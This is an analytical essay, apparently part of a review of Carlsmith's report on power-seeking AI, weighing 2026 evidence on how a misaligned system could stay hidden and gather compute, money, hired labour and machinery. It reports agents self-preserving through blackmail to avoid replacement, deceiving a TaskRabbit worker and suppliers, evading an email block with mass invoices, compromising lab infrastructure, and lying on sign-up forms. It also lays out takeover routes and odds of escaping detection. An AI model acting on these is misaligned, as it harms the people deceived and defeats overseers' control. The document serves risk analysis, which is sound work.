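Most of these checks are meant to catch people, but a suspicious payment can set off a bank's alarm whether a person or a program ordered it. The checks are less useful when the activity is ordinary. If an AI system earned money by selling a useful service, a bank might see nothing wrong, even though the system's designers never intended it to have money of its own.

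On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the team then discovered that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The monitoring worked, but the agents had already been active for some time, and the security team was watching its own institution's machines. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), added real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access before resuming them.

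Some evidence suggests that models are improving faster at breaking in than at avoiding detection. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94%. The evasion score barely changed, rising from 51% to 52%. This is one firm's comparison of two models, and a better-designed system might soon close the gap. Zero Energy can't resolve the question because it had no security team for the models to hide from.

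Hiding for a long time is much harder than hiding once. If, for illustration, a system had a 5% chance of being discovered each month, its chance of staying hidden for two years would be about 29% (0.95^24). The real chance would change as the system learned and as people improved their monitoring, and discovering one copy of a system would not necessarily reveal the others. Still, stealing money may take only a few hours, while disempowering humanity would probably take much longer, and an AI system that relied on secrecy would have to avoid every serious discovery throughout.

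Large physical projects are especially difficult to hide. Carlsmith observes that scientific research, technology development and manufacturing can all require a lot of noticeable infrastructure. A factory needs land, builders, a large electricity supply and regular deliveries, and many of the people involved would have reason to ask what it was for. Satellites can also photograph it. An AI system could therefore more easily hide an operation that still involved only software.

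Carlsmith allows that AI systems might at some point be able to act in the open, perhaps because some people supported or tolerated them. Detecting them would then no longer be enough to stop them, and the outcome would depend on whether people were willing and able to do so.

### The dispute over defensive AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who reviewed Carlsmith's report in 2021, expected correction to be much easier than Carlsmith did. In his comments, which Open Philanthropy published with Carlsmith's replies, he argued that a dangerous APS system would appear in a world already full of other capable AI. He thought hacking would be central to its chances of controlling infrastructure and armed forces, and he expected many narrow, very advanced "cyber defense" AIs to defend against it. A narrow AI does one kind of job and doesn't need broad goals or an understanding of power, so people could use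 it without creating another potential power-seeker.

Carlsmith agreed that such tools would help greatly if they worked. But he thought APS systems, or attackers in general, might keep an advantage. He also pointed out that a system could gain power by deceiving, persuading or coercing people, or by trading with them.

Carlsmith also questioned whether narrow tools would be strong enough. An APS system's planning and strategic awareness might make it better than narrow AI at many tasks that bring power. He considered this plausible but not guaranteed, and said he would find it very comforting if it were false.

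Aschenbrenner also suggested that people could tell one advanced system to fight another. He didn't think this would be very hard, even if aligning AI in general was. Carlsmith replied that a misaligned defender would itself try to seize power on some inputs, so people would first have to control its opportunities and incentives. They would also be tempted to give it more resources and autonomy to help it win.

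The evidence from 2026 partly supports both men. As Aschenbrenner predicted, AI now does a great deal of defensive work, and it has found and repaired flaws on a scale that human experts had not achieved. But general-purpose models such as Claude have done much of the most impressive work, and the models that defeated Zero Energy were also general-purpose. Defenders therefore rely partly on models that could become a threat themselves, which makes Carlsmith's question about controlling the defender more pressing. So far, though, the models have done a large amount of useful security work at people's direction.

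It is still uncertain whether attackers will keep an advantage, partly because the strongest results come from tests without a human or AI security team. Carlsmith's point about other routes does not depend on the answer, because an AI system could try to persuade or pay people even if every computer were secure. However, relying on people would make its activities harder to keep secret.

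## Computing power, copies and self-improvement

An AI system could depend less on people by doing more of the work itself, but it would need more computing power to run more copies, run each copy faster or train a successor.

More copies of an AI system help with work that can be divided into parts, such as searching a thousand programs for flaws, while speed helps when each step depends on the one before. Carlsmith repeats Bostrom's observation that a computer's clock can tick about ten million times as fast as a neuron can fire. But a large model performs billions of operations to produce each word, so an AI system doesn't necessarily think that much faster than a person. Extra copies and speed also wouldn't shorten physical processes, such as cells growing or concrete setting.

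### The cost of training and the cost of running

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. In pretraining, a developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text and adjusts the weights until it predicts that text well. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights further by rewarding success at tasks. Running the finished model uses the weights without changing them. The developer pays for training once, and each additional copy costs only the hardware and electricity to run it.

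Training Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a statement from Anthropic on programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2025). Running a model costs far less. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in AISI's Zero Energy test cost about $11 an hour, or about $96,000 for a year of continuous work. At that rate, $30 million would pay for roughly 300 copies working day and night for a year. The comparison is rough because it uses two different models, but it shows why an existing system could multiply for much less than the cost of training a new one.

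A large workforce of agents is still expensive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI agents a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth. By November, some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (2026). At that rate, one person's agents would cost more than $8 million a year.

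### Ways to get computing power

Carlsmith lists renting, buying, manufacturing and hacking as ways to get more computing power. He adds that in an economy increasingly driven by AI, computing power might be common but still hard to get, because so many others would want it.

Renting is the simplest way for an AI system to get computing power. It would need only money and a cloud account that looked legitimate. Identity checks would make this harder, and in January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed them for foreign customers of American providers. But a system could try to rent through a person or company able to pass the check, and would then depend on them not to reveal it.

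Buying chips avoids the cloud provider, but someone has to take delivery, install the machines, and supply them with electricity and cooling.

Manufacturing chips is the slowest route to more computing power. Carlsmith notes that chip factories cost billions of dollars. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which has more experience than almost anyone, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there only in late 2024. An AI system might speed up chip design, but Carlsmith cites the writer Ramez Naam's argument that hardware development includes physical steps that must happen one after another.

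Hacking could provide computing power for almost nothing, but not every computer would be useful. The best models need many specialised chips with fast connections between them, so thousands of office computers would be a poor substitute. Smaller models need much less, and Willison was running one, Qwen 3.8 27B, on a laptop in November 2026. A large system might have to choose between expensive machines closely watched by their owners and ordinary ones that could run only a weaker model.

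A system could also take over its developer's machines, which are already suitable for running it, so it would not need to copy itself anywhere. But the developer would have both the means and a strong reason to stop it. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

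### Tests of self-replication

AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) divided the skills a system would need to spread without human help into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights from where its developer keeps them, installing a copy on new hardware, and keeping that copy running for a long time. The testers wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups and gave them to five leading models in controlled settings.

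In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it met that standard in nine groups. Models could rent cloud servers, write programs that spread themselves, and copy weights protected by simple security. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. AISI later reported that the success rate on its replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

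A 60% success rate on separate tasks does not mean a 60% chance of replicating. A system with an independent 60% chance at each of four required stages would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6^4). It might be able to improve its chances by retrying failed stages, but failures could also alert people. The tests did not include a cloud provider or security team working to remove the copies.

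The failures in *RepliBench* are weak evidence about current systems, because AISI tested models released before AI became much better at hacking in 2026, and some hacking skills are also useful for replication.

### What improvement requires

More copies would let an AI system do more of what it could already do, but would not necessarily give it new abilities. Carlsmith notes that improving a system can require computing power, data, and trial and error as well as skill at AI research, and some of that trial and error can depend on slow feedback from the real world. If training the original system took enormous resources, training a better one could take even more, though training also becomes more efficient over time.

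Carlsmith distinguishes recursive self-improvement from an intelligence explosion. In recursive self-improvement, a system improves itself, then uses its better abilities to do so again. An intelligence explosion is explosive growth in the abilities of the most advanced AI, driven by AI's own contribution to research, whether or not any single system improves itself. He thinks these feedback loops could also peter out, and that anyone who expects an explosion needs to argue for it.

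The human organisations that a misaligned system had to beat would also be improving. A leading developer has many scientists, private data, large data centres and its own AI agents, and organisations are especially good at work they can divide among many people. Carlsmith adds that human abilities still limit what a company can do, and that a company made up entirely of AI systems would not have this limit. A large enough group of copies might therefore outperform a human organisation even if one copy could not.

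Training a leading model takes less computing power than many outsiders had thought. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that training most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more hardware.

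Some of that growth came after pretraining. Kaplan compares OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which predict text about equally well before reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of general capability. A system with access to its own weights might therefore make itself much more capable without repeating all of its pretraining. It would still need computing power for the reinforcement learning, and tasks on which it could reliably tell success from failure.

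Better methods also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several estimates that put the reduction at a factor of about three or four each year. At a factor of three, a training run that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 about two years from now. An AI system that did no research of its own could still benefit from methods that others published.

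Data may matter even more than the design of the model. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with every combination of each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than 10^26, so the proportions could differ for leading models.

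Small experiments can also miss improvements that are substantial only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the invented example of a method that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. He thinks this will slow AI companies' progress only a little, based on his guess about how they measure it. A system hiding on a few rented machines would be worse off because it could not afford the large runs.

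### How much AI research AI does

AI developers already use their models to build the next ones, which gives some idea of how well a system might be able to improve itself. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates of how often agents finished research tasks without human help:

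| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. A system might need the second skill to set up many copies of itself efficiently.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led, rather than just helped with, 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work. The estimate depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the rapid increase is more informative than the exact share.

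Choosing what to work on remains mostly a human job. In OpenAI's records, high-level planning made up a very small part of what agents wrote. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares progress in this area to an employee's career, in which new employees carry out set tasks, more experienced ones decide how to reach a goal, and the most senior decide which problems deserve attention. A system that could do only the first two might still make itself more efficient, but it would be less likely to find a new direction when its current methods stopped working.

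There are also signs that progress has sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the rate at which OpenAI's models improve at predicting the company's own code has been about seven times as high since February 2026 as in the preceding four years. AI's help with research may be one cause, but OpenAI's computing power also grew considerably over the same period.

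The evaluation organisation METR examined the same question at Anthropic. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. He argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had good reason to give them more computing power for experiments too, which would account for much of the acceleration.

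Tadepalli uses a simple model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, by people or AI, and C is computing power for experiments. Suppose a rogue system had enough copies to do ten times as much research labour as a rival company. With equal computing power for experiments, its software would improve about 3.5 times as fast as the company's. With only a hundredth of the company's computing power for experiments, its software would improve less than half as fast. The exponents are uncertain, but the example shows that a shortage of one input can outweigh an abundance of the other.

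Human checks slow progress too. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A system acting against its developers' wishes could skip that review, but it would then have to catch its own mistakes, including any that gave its successor different objectives.

### Copies working together

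Carlsmith thinks copies of a system might coordinate and share information much more effectively than human groups. This is plausible for copies with the same weights. They would start with the same knowledge and skills, and one could hand its notes to the others without training them first. They would probably also share blind spots, so the others could easily miss a mistake that one copy missed.

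Experiments with current agents show that coordination is not automatic. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) studied why teams of agents can behave less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

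That study is better evidence about carelessness than about how well a team could pursue power. A careless team might do more harm or make mistakes that exposed it. The remedies were also simple enough for a capable system to adopt.

Conflicting interests cause a different kind of failure. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues (2026) simulated four settings in which users shared limited resources. The group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. This finding applies more to rival systems with different objectives than to copies of one system with the same objective.

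Aschenbrenner doubted that many different AI systems could deceive people together, because they would all have to go wrong in a similar way from the start and there would be many chances for one to expose the others. In the exchange that Open Philanthropy published, Carlsmith replied that Aschenbrenner had combined misalignment, deception and coordination, which are separate issues. If nobody knows how to align APS systems, many of them could be misaligned for the same reason without cooperating. Carlsmith would expect a lot of deception in that case, but not a joint plan. He agreed that people should try to reward systems for exposing each other, though he thought this would be a temporary fix at best.

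### Cutting off computing power by force

Aschenbrenner thought that AI's dependence on computing power would make a rogue system easy to stop, because chips and data centres are physical objects that a state can seize or destroy. If a system began to take over, he suggested, the US Navy could intercept shipments of chips and Tomahawk missiles could destroy the data centres. He expected that a system would need most of the world's computing power, or at least a large part of it, to take over the world, and he saw no reason why people would let it.

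Carlsmith replied that a system might be a serious threat with much less computing power. Building a biological weapon, for instance, would require access to laboratories but not necessarily much computing power. Training uses the most, and a misaligned system would already have been trained. The system could also improve its software to do more with the hardware it had. Carlsmith also did not assume a single system housed in a few known buildings, or one that would fail to anticipate an attack.

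He also doubted that governments would act in time. A system could persuade, deceive or coerce people into giving it computing power, and some of the dangerous activity might happen inside companies or governments. Officials might be unsure whether anything was wrong, might find intervention too costly, or might face too many projects to stop them all. In the worst case, a system might have so many backup copies that removing them would require what Carlsmith calls a technological "reset", such as shutting down the internet.

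The cost figures support Carlsmith's point that a system could survive on little computing power. They also support Aschenbrenner's view of its prospects for growth, because a system with few machines could run only a limited number of copies and would struggle to match a large developer's experiments. Destroying data centres would therefore do more to slow a system's growth than to eliminate it, unless people knew where every copy was.

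How the world uses its computing power also complicates an attack. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's growth, estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power probably had access to less than half of the world's total. Google and Meta together own about a third, but much of that serves Google's cloud customers or runs content recommendations. This concentrated ownership would leave governments with fewer owners to deal with, but missile strikes on shared data centres would also destroy services that many people rely on.

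States and companies can restrict computing power without using weapons. Anthropic calls computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and says it could be important in any agreement to slow development (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

OpenAI's own restrictions in August 2026 show how such limits can work. After finding preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company required researchers to run it in more secure environments. OpenAI reports that the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed. Researchers' greater use of other models made up for about 85% of the fall. OpenAI could limit Astra this quickly because it owned or controlled the machines, knew what was running on them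 and had decided to act, whereas Carlsmith's objections concern situations where nobody is in that position.

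## Money and hired workers

An AI system with money can buy more computing power and hire people to do things software can't. Carlsmith lists financial resources and human labour as separate mechanisms, but each makes the other easier to get. The system needs money to hire people, and often can't earn it without someone to open a bank account, sign a lease or deliver goods.

### Four ways to get money

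Carlsmith expects the amount of money a system could control to depend partly on its starting position. Each of the four routes he lists also has its own limits.

Theft can bring in a lot of money quickly. 80,000 Hours gives the example of hackers who stole $624 million from Ronin Network, a cryptocurrency service, without anyone noticing for six days. Keeping the money is harder. A bank can freeze an account and sometimes recover a transfer. Nobody can simply reverse a Bitcoin payment, but the ledger is public, so investigators can follow the coins and ask exchanges not to convert them into ordinary currency.

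Investing requires starting capital, and brokers usually check customers' identities. A forecast is also profitable only if it is better than those of other traders, many of whom use AI too. In autumn 2025, the company Nof1 gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two weeks. Two made a profit and four lost money, but the test was too short to separate skill from luck.

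Selling useful work attracts less suspicion because customers pay willingly. The main difficulty is competition. If a system is no better than models anyone can rent, customers can get the same work for roughly the cost of the computing power, which leaves little profit. A much better system could charge more, but only until rivals caught up.

A single wealthy supporter could provide an AI system with capital, bank accounts and a legal identity. In 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on social media under its creator's supervision. The gift shows that a chatbot can attract money without selling anything. But a supporter can stop paying, so a system that relied on one would have to keep that person's trust.

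### AI agents in business

Most of the recent evidence concerns selling. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, worked with Anthropic on a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius, an agent based on the model Claude, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. The shop lost money at first. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, in which the business expanded to New York and London and weekly losses became rare.

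Claudius worked under favourable conditions. The shop was in its customers' workplace, and people stacked the shelves and got the agent out of trouble. Claudius was ready to agree to buy onions at a fixed price in the future until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids this. It also had to check with a human before making purchases.

In a harder test, Andon Labs gave an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini, a budget of $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet service, secured a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also ordered canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, and 3,000 rubber gloves. In about a month, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, including some setup costs. Tuutti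 (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

Agents that had to invent their own businesses did no better. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven models received $300 each, a computer, a bank account and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. They earned nothing from customers, spent about $360 of their own money, and cost another $2,800 to run.

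Two of the agents used methods that a power-seeking system might also try. One, based on Grok 4.5, collected email addresses from a public job-seekers' thread and sent unwanted offers to rewrite people's CVs. The other, based on Qwen 3.8, offered to check people's software and sent so many messages that email providers blocked it. Within three days, it had found a way around the block by sending strangers 50 invoices, for a total of $12,350, through the payment company Stripe, which emailed the invoices itself. Recipients complained, and Bottleneck Labs stopped the agent and cancelled the invoices.

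On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs began a larger test. Three leading models each started five businesses, with $1,000 for every business and a ban on unsolicited messages. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a loss for all 15. The test lasted 77 hours, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, gives the results for each model:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
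|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

The losses exclude the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least because it spent the least. It also turned away some paying customers because it applied a rule about delivery times too literally. Claude Fable 5.2 found customers for building-permit reports and funeral programmes, but spent more on advertising than it earned. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its adverts bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people.

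Many human businesses also lose money in their first three days, so this test is weak evidence about what the same models could earn in a year. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales, even though it broke into AISI's hardest simulated network on every attempt. Unlike a break-in, which depends on finding the right sequence of commands, a sale depends on strangers wanting the product and trusting the seller enough to pay.

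Models do much better with simulated customers. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs an imaginary vending-machine business for a year. GPT-6 Astra finished with $15,515 on average. The gap between simulated and real results is a reason to distrust forecasts of AI income based on simulations.

### Four ways to get people to work

Payment is the simplest of the four methods Carlsmith lists, because workers don't have to share the system's aims or even know what they are. It requires money, a way to send it, and a way to check that the work was done. Carlsmith includes payments to people willing to break the law. They would probably charge more for the risk, and the system couldn't realistically sue them if they kept the money without doing the job.

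An AI system could promise people wealth, power or health without spending anything at first, but they would have to believe it. A system with no assets or legal standing would have trouble convincing a careful person that it would keep its word. One that had already made its supporters rich would find this much easier. Broken promises would also damage its reputation, unless it could keep finding people who hadn't heard about them.

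Persuasion can involve honest argument, moral appeals or deception. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models misled their simulated suppliers. For instance, Claude Opus 5.5 made up past prices, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Real suppliers could respond by demanding payment in advance.

People have used AI to deceive employees who control large sums. In 2024, a worker at the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated imitations of colleagues. Human criminals ran the fraud and had accounts ready to receive the money, so the case shows how well such deception can work, but not that an AI system could organise the whole crime.

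A test that OpenAI described in 2023 is often cited as the first case of an AI system hiring a person. An early version of GPT-4 asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a visual impairment, and the worker helped. The test showed that a model could invent a convincing lie to get a task done. But researchers had set up the exercise and carried out the model's actions on the website, so it did not show that GPT-4 could hire someone independently.

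Coercion requires a threat the victim fears, such as physical harm or the release of private information. In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several developers would blackmail a fictional executive in a simulated company to avoid being replaced. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, so the result is weak evidence of how often this would happen in practice. Blackmail is risky because every victim has a reason to go to the police. A system could coerce people more safely once it had enough power to protect itself from them.

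### Whether an internet connection is enough

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, thought a sufficiently intelligent system could easily get money and labour. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he wrote that much could be done in the modern world "with just an internet connection", including obtaining currency anonymously and hiring people for physical tasks without meeting them. This was part of his case that thinking ability is the main obstacle to a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others.

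The claim about money is partly right. Anyone can create a cryptocurrency wallet without giving a name, and a program can hold the key to it. But most landlords, laboratories and cloud providers want ordinary money from an identifiable customer. In both the Bottleneck Labs experiment and Andon Labs' test of 15 businesses, people supplied the bank accounts before the agents began.

Online forms were a less consistent obstacle. In Andon Labs' test, as Faisal describes it, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered a made-up date of birth to get through a sign-up form. Claude Fable 5.2 refused because that would be "a false statement about identity". GPT-6.2 Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and asked for human help 21 times. Some of these barriers held only because the models were unwilling to lie or to act without authority, and nobody could count on a misaligned system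 to be unwilling. A bank that asks for a passport and a live photograph is harder to fool, though not impossible.

New payment systems could strengthen or weaken these checks. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, attaches a signed record to an agent's purchase, showing what a person has authorised. This makes it easier to trace the agent's spending to someone responsible. Coinbase's x402 system lets a program pay for an online service in cryptocurrency without opening an account with the seller, which could help an agent that no person is responsible for.

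The part of Soares's claim about hiring has now been tested directly, and an AI agent can find and pay a stranger for a small, ordinary errand. RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks, opened on 1 February 2026, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. Semafor reports that an agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer supply was low and paid a person to deliver more.

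The site has far more people offering to work than jobs offered by agents. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, counted 303 public listings about three weeks after the launch, when the site claimed 539,000 registered workers. The median pay was $25 per worker, and the median listing had 29 applications. Software posted 99 of the listings, but a person could have been directing it. Only 37 were marked as completed, and 35 of those recorded no worker as having filled a place.

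The market was still small in May. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 listings, of which the site labelled the employer as an agent or bot in only 72. More than half of the 779 were marked cancelled, though it is unclear how many of these had led to work first. Two rival sites had one listing between them.

YeckehZaare focuses mainly on how employers check the work. Nearly half of the listings asked for something in the physical world, and 37% wanted photographs as proof. Absent employers have to rely on such evidence, which workers can fake. Checking becomes harder as the work becomes more skilled. A photograph is good evidence of a beer delivery but poor evidence that someone carried out a chemical process correctly.

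The law also makes it harder for an AI to hire workers. An Iranian lawyer who signed up as a worker explains in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) that an AI agent has no legal identity, so someone else must be the party to any contract, such as the agent's developer or the account owner. The lawyer found that payments went through ordinary cards and bank transfers, and that the site did not offer jobs in Iran. Banks and governments could therefore cut off payments to workers much as they do with other businesses.

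Longer-term employment has also needed a company behind the agent. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. But the staff are legally employees of Andon Labs, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. Luna later dismissed a worker after someone reminded it of its own policy, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, which also describes a visit when Luna was offline and an employee could not take a customer's money because nobody had authorised it.

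Soares was right that a system can hire people it never meets. It would not need a special website, because it could pretend to be human and use ordinary freelance sites, where clients and workers never meet. It could also divide a project into small errands so that no worker understood the whole, a danger that the lawyer in JURIST discusses. But it would then have to find, pay and check more people, and a mistake by any of them could ruin the result.

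Carlsmith replied to Soares that he found it harder to tell a convincing story in which a system gained a decisive strategic advantage through persuasion, ordinary economic activity or seizing existing weapons and infrastructure, especially without assuming unlimited hacking ability. Soares placed more weight on radical new technology. If Soares is right about that technology, a system might need only a few people to do the right physical tasks, and today's small market for hired help would offer less protection than it seems to.

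### What a modest income would buy

GPT-6 Astra's simulated vending business made about $15,000 in a year, or $41 a day. Suppose an agent could make the same amount in the real world after paying all its costs. Suppose also that a well-equipped laboratory costs $10 million, a national election campaign $1 billion and a large data centre $10 billion. These round numbers are illustrative, and actual costs vary widely.

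| Income | Total after one year | Share of laboratory | Share of campaign | Share of data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent making $41 a day | $15,000 | 0.15% | 0.0015% | 0.00015% |
| 1,000 agents making $41 a day each | $15 million | 150% | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| $1,000 growing by 1% a day | $37,800 | 0.38% | 0.0038% | 0.00038% |
| $1,000 growing by 2% a day | $1.38 million | 14% | 0.14% | 0.014% |

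One agent's income would pay for about 600 tasks at RentAHuman's median price, but few larger purchases. A thousand agents could afford the laboratory if each found a separate way to make $41 a day after computing costs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in the Zero Energy test cost $11 an hour. At that rate, an agent working day and night would need to earn about $305 a day to have $41 left.

The last two rows assume that a system reinvests everything it makes, so its money grows by the same percentage each day. The total after a year is 1,000 × (1 + r)^365, where r is the daily rate of growth. Doubling r from 1% to 2% makes the total about 36 times as large, and a second year at 2% would bring it to $1.9 billion. But growth of 2% a day means doubling in size every five weeks, and a real business would run out of customers or attract competitors long before the second year ended. Calculations like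 this can therefore make a takeover through business look easier than it would be.

An AI system's starting position could therefore matter more than its skill at making money. At $41 a day, earning the $100,000 that Andon Labs gave Luna would take more than six years. A large company that let an AI system manage its budget could give the system access to thousands of times as much. That system would not have to earn the money, pass an identity check or find its first employee, because the company would already have done all three.

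## Automated machinery, new technology and weapons

Carlsmith expects factories, laboratories, vehicles, power grids and weapons to be much easier for an AI system to control if they need little human labour, because the people it hires, unlike machines, can refuse an order or go to the police. Software that sends a machine its instructions can also change them, but in a factory with 500 employees, those employees would have to go along with the change or fail to notice it.

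Carlsmith also expects companies to have automated more machinery, for ordinary commercial reasons, by the time anyone builds APS systems. A power-seeking system would then only need access to that machinery, either by breaking in or because the owner had put it in charge.

Carlsmith thinks general-purpose robots and fast, precise, flexible manufacturing would matter most. An AI system that took over today's car plants could make cars, which would be of limited use to it. With flexible machines, it could choose what to make, including more machines.

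### Robots in factories

The world's factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. The federation expects annual installations to reach 806,000 in 2029.

People still greatly outnumber robots in manufacturing. Demaitre (2026), in *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*, says that in 2024 there were 267 robots per 10,000 employees in Western Europe, 204 in North America and 131 in Asia. Even Western Europe had about 37 employees for every robot.

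Most industrial robots are much less flexible than the machines Carlsmith has in mind. A typical one is an arm that repeats a programmed movement at a fixed station, while people bring it parts, change its tools and clear jams. An intruder could make the arm ruin products or injure someone, but couldn't easily make it produce something new.

### Robots that can do many jobs

AI developers are trying to remove that limit. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced what Google DeepMind calls its most capable vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions in words into a robot's movements. DeepMind tested it with the humanoid robot Apollo 2 on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them in the right containers with a 96% success rate, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades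 Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

The trial was a proof of concept. DeepMind did not disclose how long it lasted, how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line moved, according to a Chinese-language article, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). A 96% success rate may be too low for a factory with nobody there to correct mistakes. If the robot had an independent 96% chance of handling each bracket correctly, it would handle 50 in a row without an error only about 13% of the time (0.96^50).

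Results in DeepMind's own laboratory varied much more by task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the new model closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, moved a hanging cup to a table in 75% and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. The previous model had never succeeded at the toolbox or dustpan task.

General-purpose language models can now control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model got five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

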